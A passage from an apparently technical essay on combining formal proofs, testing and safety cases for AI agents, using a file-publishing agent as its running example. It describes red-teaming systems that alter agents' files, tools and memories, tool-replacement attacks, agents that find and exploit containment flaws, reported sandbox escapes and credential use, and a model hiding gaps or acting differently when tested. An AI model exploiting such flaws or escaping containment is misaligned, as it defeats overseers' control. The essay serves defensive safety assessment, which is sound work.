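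Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured how well the loop finds bugs. They used 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from real network protocols and embedded controllers, treating each as a black box. When the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate model took only 3.4 per cent as many queries to find violations as checking just the final one. In one demanding set of industrial benchmarks, the loop found 94 per cent of the violations even though the full models could not be learned. The tests simulated the systems from the learned models, so they do not show how well the method works with an unreliable network or an imperfect reset.

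Pellen and colleagues call a known limit on the number of states "typically unrealistic" and think black-box checking is mainly for finding bugs quickly. Without such a limit, the tester stops when time runs out. For safety properties, Peled and colleagues show that if the search has found no error by then, either the system is correct, or both the system and its smallest counterexample are larger than a certain size, which grows with the time spent. A company could report this as a bound on how simple any remaining leak can be.

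### Refinement when results are uncertain

Both loops so far assume that a path is either possible or impossible. When paths have probabilities, a single path may not be enough to show that a system is unsafe. In the file example with a human reviewer, suppose the company accepts a leak risk of at most 15 per cent and the agent may request access twice. The path through the first request has a probability of 10 per cent and the path through the second 9 per cent. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they bring the risk to 19 per cent.

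Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, extended Clarke and colleagues' method to such cases. Their counterexamples are small Markov decision processes, which keep some of the agent's choices open, because they show that a collection of paths, a tree or a Markov chain is not always enough. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find one in which every part is needed for the violation. The analyst then checks whether the original process can reproduce the counterexample in the way the coarse model did, and splits states in the coarse model if it cannot.

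This method covers only the part of the loop that removes false alarms. Chadha and Viswanathan assume that the original process and its probabilities are known exactly, so no test could show that the process was wrong. For an agent's environment, the company would have to estimate the probabilities from logs and allow for estimation error, as Baheri and Wei do.

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, build the model from an agent's experience. As the agent explores an unfamiliar environment, software groups the states it visits into a smaller model and estimates the probability of each change between states from how often it occurred. If that model violates the safety requirement, a checker extracts small counterexamples and turns them into simulations. The agent trains in these until it learns to avoid the dangerous choices, then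 resumes exploring. When it meets a new unsafe state, the software corrects the model. In preliminary experiments, the method reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3 per cent compared with standard learning algorithms.

Here the tests do correct the model, but the model cannot support a proof because Ji and Filieri treat every state as safe until the agent finds otherwise, which is the opposite of an over-approximation. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that has to explore to learn, and their aim is to reduce accidents during training. In the file environment, the same rule would leave the nightly job out of the model until the night it published the text. Ji and Filieri also use the counterexamples to change the agent's behaviour, and do not test them on the real system to see whether they are spurious.

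### Red-teaming that changes the environment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the testing half much further in *OpenART Arena*. They built a red-teaming system that changes an agent's surroundings while it works on an ordinary task. The task and the definition of unsafe behaviour stay fixed, but the attacker may alter things such as the agent's files, tools, stored memories and current plan. After each round, a program scores the result, and the attacker uses the score to choose the next change. The attacker organises possible changes by their prerequisites, so it can make one change early that allows another later.

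The test set contains 10,513 scenarios in 50 fields of work, which take a median of 97 tool calls to complete. A scenario enters the set only if its scoring program correctly classifies a planted safe outcome and a planted unsafe one. Human auditors checked a sample of these programs and judged 99.3 per cent correct. The researchers tested 15 agent programs with five language models each, and the attacks succeeded in 85.0 per cent of cases overall. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 59.2 per cent, and highest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 94.7 per cent. The attacker could change the environment and try again after each failure, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the agents misbehave in normal use.

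Letting the attacker change the agent's surroundings as well as its instructions added about 2 percentage points in the simplest scenarios and about 17 in the most complex. After an agent first used something the attacker had altered, it typically took another 37 actions before doing anything unsafe, so a bounded model check that stopped after ten or twelve steps would probably miss most such failures.

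A proof with a havoc model already covers much of what Chen, Wang and colleagues found, such as a planted file that leads the agent to publish a secret. But in one type of attack, a tool keeps its name and input format while doing something else or sending data to a new destination. A model that describes the original tool is then missing a transition, even though the list of tools looks the same. Attacks that altered only the agent's tools succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For a proof to cover them, the analyst has to include tool replacement among the modelled events or show that nobody can replace a tool.

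OpenART would be a good source of counterexamples for correcting a formal model of the environment, but it has no such model. Its attacker searches for promising changes but never tries to show that none remain. When an attack fails, the system tries another.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a two-way loop for AI agents, in which a formal model guides the tests and the results revise the model. It describes each tool by its conditions and effects, much like the table of four file tools, and connects two tools if the effect of one can satisfy a condition of the other. The system builds a path backwards from a tool that could cause harm, writes an innocent request that might lead an agent along that path, and runs the agent. If the agent causes harm, the system looks for variations with other tools. If the agent gets stuck, the system revises the conditions of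 the tool where the agent stopped, updates the connections and builds a new route to that point.

In a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools, an average of 19.2 per cent of the method's scenarios led to harm, compared with 10.5 per cent for the better of two earlier methods. The rate ranged from 7.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6 per cent for GLM-5.2. The agents used an average of only 41.5 per cent of the tools, though this was about three times as many as with the better earlier method.

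Jung and colleagues' X-AgentRed finds problems well, but it could not prove that none exist. It relies on a language model to identify which tools connect, so it may miss a real connection. It also samples paths at random instead of checking them all. Claude Opus 4.8 simulates the services' responses, so a run may get stuck on a restriction that the real services don't have. When the system makes a tool's conditions stricter after a blocked run, it may rule out a usable route because one attempt failed. Such a mistake would only make a search miss an attack, but it could invalidate a proof that no attack exists.

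The published methods therefore supply different parts of the loop:

| Method | Finds paths in a model | Tries them out | Corrects the model from tests | Can prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Yes | Against a full description | No | Yes, if the description is right |
| Peled and colleagues | Yes | On the real system | Yes | Yes, if the limit on states is right |
| Chadha and Viswanathan | Yes | Against a full description | No | Yes, if the description is right |
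| Ji and Filieri | Yes | No, uses them for training | Yes | No |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | No | Tests without a model | No | No |
| Jung and colleagues | A random sample | In simulated services | Yes | No |

Of these methods, only black-box checking uses counterexamples to refine the formal model and then checks the revised model, and it does so for finite, deterministic systems with known inputs. None of the methods does this for an AI agent in an open environment. A practical first step would be to apply black-box checking to the tools and permission code, which come closest to meeting its assumptions, and to use systems like OpenART and X-AgentRed to look for events that the resulting model leaves out.

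### What it means when the loop stops

If the loop stops because a run reached the dangerous state, the company has a confirmed leak and needs no theory to interpret it. Even a leak that only a script could carry out shows that the environment is unsafe for some possible agent, even if the current agent is unable or unwilling to take that route.

If the loop stops with unresolved paths, the environment may be safe, but the company has no proof that it is. Reporting the number of attempts on each path would help readers judge the evidence, but it would not justify dropping a path from the list.

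The best outcome is a model that has no path to the dangerous state and matches every test. If the tests also cover every system up to a justified limit on the number of states, the result is a proof for the environment as it was during testing. Otherwise, the proof applies only to the model, and the evidence that the model is complete is statistical. Suppose the company compares its model with 300 full days of activity, drawn at random from the calendar, and finds no mismatch. By the rule of three, unmodelled events occur on at most about 1 per cent of days. There is still a 44 per cent chance that all 300 tests would miss a job that publishes the folder once a year, at the end of the accounting year.

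## Combining tests and proofs in a safety case

When the refinement loop ends with a model that has no route to the dangerous state, the company has a proof, test records and some idea of what its agent can do. A safety case has to connect this evidence to the outcome its managers care about, which is whether the confidential text will become public. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case argue about outcomes, so "we verified the permission rules and hired a red team" would not be one, even if true. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe such arguments as defensible. A company that wants to defend its own should say in advance what evidence would make it give up each claim.

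### A case for the file agent

Suppose staff put ordinary reports in the shared folder and the agent's task is to publish them. The company keeps all four tools and adds the nightly job to its model. Because the Publish tool and the nightly job both release whatever is in the folder, the company installs a layer that blocks copying of the confidential text into the folder. The safety case covers this file system, this agent and these tools for one year, during which the company expects about 1,000 runs.

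The top claim is that the confidential text will not become public during that year. It follows from three narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **No modelled route:** no sequence of actions and events in the model makes P true | A machine-checked proof, and a check that the agent can still publish an ordinary report | A counterexample, a contradiction in the model, or a leak that the definition of P does not cover |
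| **Complete model:** the model contains every real route, except those that exploit a flaw in the software beneath it | Inspection, conformance tests, red-teaming, and run-time checks of the model's assumptions | Any recorded event that the model does not allow, even a harmless one |
| **No exploit:** the agent cannot find and use a flaw in that software | Elicitation with fine-tuning, suitable tools and a rising budget, with a margin for better methods | A success on a comparable flaw, a method that uses up the margin, or signs that the agent held back |

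The proof begins with F and P both false. The layer stops Copy from making F true, and Publish and the nightly job can make P true only if F is true. Both facts therefore stay false whatever the agent does.

Showing that the model is complete takes much more work. Inspectors have to list every account, scheduled job, backup and network connection that touches the folder. Testers then compare the model with whole days of recorded activity, and red-teamers look for anything the inspectors missed. Once the agent is in use, a program can check each change to the folder against the model and stop the agent if the model does not allow it. Repairing the model after a mismatch does not restore the old level of confidence, because a company that discovers the nightly job after its inspection has learned that its inspections miss things.

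The claim about exploits is an inability argument, included because nobody can list every flaw in an operating system. In terms of the four nested sets, the model no longer has to contain everything that any actor could do (Possible), only what this agent could do under some elicitation (Elicitable). The drawback is that part of the case now depends on which AI the company connects. Strong evidence of inability also cannot make up for a poor inspection, because an agent needs no skill to leak a text through a job that publishes the folder every night.

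### Adding up the doubts

Let W be the event that at least one of the three claims is false, L the event that the text leaks during the year, and b an upper limit on the probability of a leak if all three claims are true. Then

P(L) = P(W) × P(L | W) + P(not W) × P(L | not W) ≤ P(W) + b.

If the claims are true, the proof rules out a leak, so b is 0. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the proof or its specification is wrong, a 6 per cent chance that the model is incomplete, and a 3 per cent chance that the agent can exploit a flaw. As with the premises of an inability argument, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of these figures, so the text leaks with probability at most 10 per cent.

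If the layer allowed rare exceptions, b would no longer be 0. A certificate like Baheri and Wei's might limit the risk to 0.002 per cent per run. Over 1,000 runs, that comes to at most 2 per cent, which raises the total to 12 per cent.

The doubts are judgements, but experience can give them some basis. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* estimates the chance that a system is imperfect from the operating record of earlier, similar systems. If the company had built 29 similar environment models, and years of use had revealed no omission in any of them, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of such models have an omission that years of use would reveal. Few companies have such a record for anything resembling an AI agent's environment, so a 6 per cent doubt about completeness may be optimistic.

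### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

The additive bound assumes that any flaw in the protection causes a leak. In practice, the agent also has to do something that the layer should have stopped, and tests give some idea of how often it does. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out when an assessor may multiply two figures like these, the probability of a flaw and the rate of such actions.

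Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor on their own. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim the software was free of faults. Instead, the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its engineers might have been able to claim it had no design faults at all.

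Assessors can't multiply the failure rates of two complex systems to get the probability that both fail, because some demands are difficult for both. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and each system independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

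Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different number for the simple system. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B

= p_A × p_B.

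The inequality conservatively assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The final step is valid because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand, so learning that it has one tells an assessor nothing about whether A will fail this time. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that B has a fault, the probability that the pair fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

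To apply the rule to the file agent, we treat the layer as the simple system and count the agent as failing whenever it attempts something the layer must refuse, such as copying the confidential text. If the agent makes such an attempt in 1 per cent of runs and the company has a 10 per cent doubt about the protection, the probability of a leak in one run is at most 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 per cent.

That figure is for a single run. A flaw in the layer stays there from one run to the next, so the agent needs to make only one attempt during the whole period. If attempts in different runs are independent, the limit for n runs is p_B × (1 − (1 − p_A)^n):

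| Runs | Limit on the probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% |

Over the company's year of 1,000 runs, the product rule therefore gives almost exactly the same limit as the additive bound. The product rule would help if attempts were much rarer. At one attempt in 100,000 runs, the limit for the year would be 0.1 per cent.

### Doubts that affect both figures

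The tests and the proof may share a mistake. If the company defines the confidential text as the exact wording of the file, neither the graders nor the proof will count a close paraphrase as a leak. Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared mistakes by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both systems, which gives a limit of

C + p_A × p_B.

For the file agent, C should also cover routes that involve no forbidden request, such as a backup service that publishes the original file. If C is 1 per cent, the limit for a single run is 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from C. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value of C for a system like the reactor's. They note that British assessors commonly reject claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about the requirements always remains. Under that convention, an assessor would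 reject a claim that an AI system meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million.

The figure for p_B has to include doubt about the specification and the environment model as well as about the prover. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a test or an analysis reveals a fault in the supposedly perfect system, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the engineers have to replace that system.

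Assessors don't know the true values of p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be related. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this second difficulty. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the company did careful work, in which case both numbers are zero. Otherwise the agent attempts a leak in 2 per cent of runs and the layer is 20 per cent likely to have a flaw. Multiplying the averages, 1 per cent and 10 per cent, gives 0.1 per cent, but the expected product is half of 2 per cent times 20 per cent, or 0.2 per cent. Clean operation can reduce such doubts, and *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to update a cautious estimate after a number of demands without a failure.

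### An agent that notices the flaw

A more serious problem for AI agents is that the product rule's independence step may be false. Unlike the reactor's primary software, which does not search the secondary system for faults, an agent can explore the layer that contains it, notice a flaw and use it in every run. P(A fails | B is imperfect) is then 1 instead of 0.01, and the limit returns to 10 per cent even for a single run.

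The agent does not need hostile aims to behave this way, because a gap in the layer may be the quickest way to finish its task. The limit for one run is p_B × a′, where a′ is the rate at which the agent attempts a leak when there is a flaw it could notice. If a′ is 20 per cent, the limit is 2 per cent.

Test runs reveal a′ only if the flaw is present during the test and the agent has a fair chance to find it. If the company tested the agent on the real system and the layer had an obvious gap, 300 runs would probably have exposed an agent that exploited every gap. The runs would have missed such an agent if the test copy lacked the gap, if finding it took longer than the test allowed, or if the agent recognised the test and held back.

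A new AI model may also respond differently to obstacles. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, built to work towards an objective for long periods, often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. This happened, for example, in an internal evaluation where the task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. If evaluators measured the attempt rate on a model that gives up, their figure would be far too low for one that persists.

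Evaluators can estimate a′ by planting flaws. Anthropic came close to measuring it by testing Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. If that rate applied to the file agent, the limit for one run would be 0.31 per cent. But for the estimate to hold, the planted flaws would have to resemble the unknown real ones, and Mythos 5.2 often suspected that it was being tested. A company that cannot rule out an agent that exploits every flaw it finds should use the additive bound.

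### Using the model to choose what to test

The environment model can also make elicitation more efficient by identifying the steps common to every harmful route. An analyst deletes one action from the model and repeats the reachability analysis. If the dangerous state is then unreachable, every modelled route to it uses that action. In the file environment with the nightly job and without the layer, deleting any one of Read, Request write access or Copy makes the leak impossible. Deleting Publish does not, because the job can still release the text.

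Sometimes no single action is part of every route. The analyst can then look for a small set of actions that includes at least one from each route, known as a cut. A leak along any modelled route requires the agent to complete some action in the cut, so the probability of such a leak is at most

Σ P(the agent completes c),

where the sum runs over the actions c in the cut. This is valid however the actions depend on one another.

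Elicitation is worth the expense only for steps that require skill. Testing whether an agent can read a file wastes money, because any agent that can call a tool can do it. With the layer in place, the analyst can add an action called Bypass, which puts the confidential text in the folder despite the layer. Every route to a leak then goes through Bypass, so the capability that matters is the agent's ability to carry it out.

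Red-teamers can give the agent the layer's code, start each run after the agent has read the file and gained write access, and reward it whenever the text appears in the folder. The environment model also helps in choosing proxy tasks for an inability argument, because it can be used to prove which steps are necessary, at least for the routes it contains.

Testing only a step that every route needs can give a much lower limit from the same number of runs. Suppose a red team can do 6,000 runs and the model has 12 steps. If the team divides the runs evenly, each step gets 500, and if no run succeeds, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.6 per cent on each step. If every route needs Bypass, the team can use all 6,000 runs on that step. If none succeeds, the limit on the whole leak is 0.05 per cent for that kind of elicitation.

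*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team might build a suitable model. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to colleagues.

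Doshi and colleagues start with a hazard analysis. They identify the people the agent affects, what those people value, what they could lose, and which behaviour would cause the loss. They turn the results into rules that software can enforce, such as a rule that an email must exclude any information that is private from its recipient. They then describe the tools in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser does bounded model checking. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that sent private data to an outside address. With them, it found no leak, and the agent could still reschedule an event and tell the participants.

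All such leaks go through the email tool, and the rule protecting it relies on labels that mark data as private. Red-teamers should therefore focus on whether private information can reach an email with a missing or wrong label, for example because a tool tagged the appointment's title as public. The Alloy result does not rule this out, because the model takes the labels as given. Doshi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

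The model may show a step as necessary when it is not. Before the company knew about the nightly job, its model included Publish in every route. A red team that concentrated on stopping Publish would have spent its whole budget on a tool that the leak did not require. Some of the testing budget should therefore go to runs with no assigned route.

### How long the evidence lasts

The parts of the case expire for different reasons:

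| Change | Proof about the interface | Evidence that the model is complete | Evidence that the agent cannot exploit a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Still valid | Mostly still valid | Expires |
| Better elicitation method | Still valid | Still valid | Expires when the method uses up the margin |
| New tool, scheduled job or connection | Analyst must redo it | Expires | Still valid for the software that evaluators tested |
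| Someone publishes a flaw in the operating system | Still valid | Still valid | Expires, because the agent no longer has to find the flaw |

The evidence of completeness is less likely than the proof to remain valid for a new AI model. A more capable agent may use parts of the environment that its predecessor never visited, so records of the old agent's behaviour are a poorer guide to what the new one will do.

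Companies often replace an AI model in a single, well-publicised step, but administrators may change a file system every few days without considering the effect on the agent. If they make two changes a week and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a route that the formal model omits, the probability of at least one such route reaches 9.9 per cent after a year. That alone would double the company's total doubt. The company can limit this risk by recording the exact configuration that the proof describes and refusing to start the agent if anything differs.

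The additive bound shows which renewal matters most. If a new AI model raises the doubt about exploits from 3 to 20 per cent, the total rises from 10 to 27 per cent, even though the proof is as good as before. The company might reasonably delay the new model until it has repeated the elicitation, or isolate the file system better so that an exploit would give the agent less.

### A certificate for agent skills

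*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to attach evidence to a product and recheck it each time the product starts. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its manifest lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or sending data over a network. Metere's scheme grades each skill as unverified, declared, tested or formal. The top grade requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its manifest.

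Metere separates the scripts from the language model because they need different methods. An analyser over-approximates each script's effects and compares the result with the manifest. For the language model, Metere uses a havoc model behind an interface that rejects requests for capabilities outside the manifest.

A solver then searches sequences of requests up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything undeclared, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences of eight requests. The whole procedure produces either a certificate or a counterexample. A run-time check also tests the real system by comparing the effects that occurred with those the system approved. The company using the skill can recheck the evidence at start-up without trusting whoever produced it.

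For the file agent, such a certificate would be useful but insufficient. A skill that declares reading, copying and publishing in its manifest could leak the confidential text using only those capabilities. The certificate helps establish which actions can occur, which is part of showing that the model is complete. The company would still need reachability analysis to find out what those actions can do together.

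### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of a safety case to training, when a model may still be changing and its alignment is least certain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

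The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the guidelines' recommendation that developers repeatedly red-team their sandboxes, research infrastructure and network perimeter using checkpoints from frontier training runs. The recommendation also covers every service a model could access during training, such as a cache of internet pages. Repeating the tests addresses the problem of evidence expiring, because a model in training may become more capable than the one that last tested its sandbox.

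According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), a second team member must look for holes in each safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Auditors must have enough access to check the case's contents, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a newly discovered problem, such as a vulnerability, could invalidate the case. For the file agent, these rules would mean searching for defeaters before use and planning how to act on any that appear later.

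The attacks have already exposed defeaters. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that red-teaming agents found weaknesses including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. In a formal model of the training environment, each would be either a missing transition or a flaw in software assumed to be correct. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

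By November, OpenAI was running this testing continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to release. Its policy was to train frontier models without live internet access.

Testing containment with the strongest available models is a sensible way to find escape routes that human testers would miss. It gives direct evidence of what these models can achieve in the environment within their budget, and OpenAI can close any route they use to escape. If they fail to escape, a route may still exist, and a model with the goal of escaping later would have a reason not to report a gap. A proof about the interface could cover some of the routes the models miss, provided that the virtual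 machines and networks match the proof's assumptions.

Outside assessors will test some of the claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether strong evaluations and red-teaming can elicit such subversion. It will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

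If Apollo Research finds no subversion in these tests, it will have evidence of a low attempt rate. To use that rate in a bound on escape, OpenAI would also need to know whether the rate stays low when the sandbox has a real gap that the model can find.
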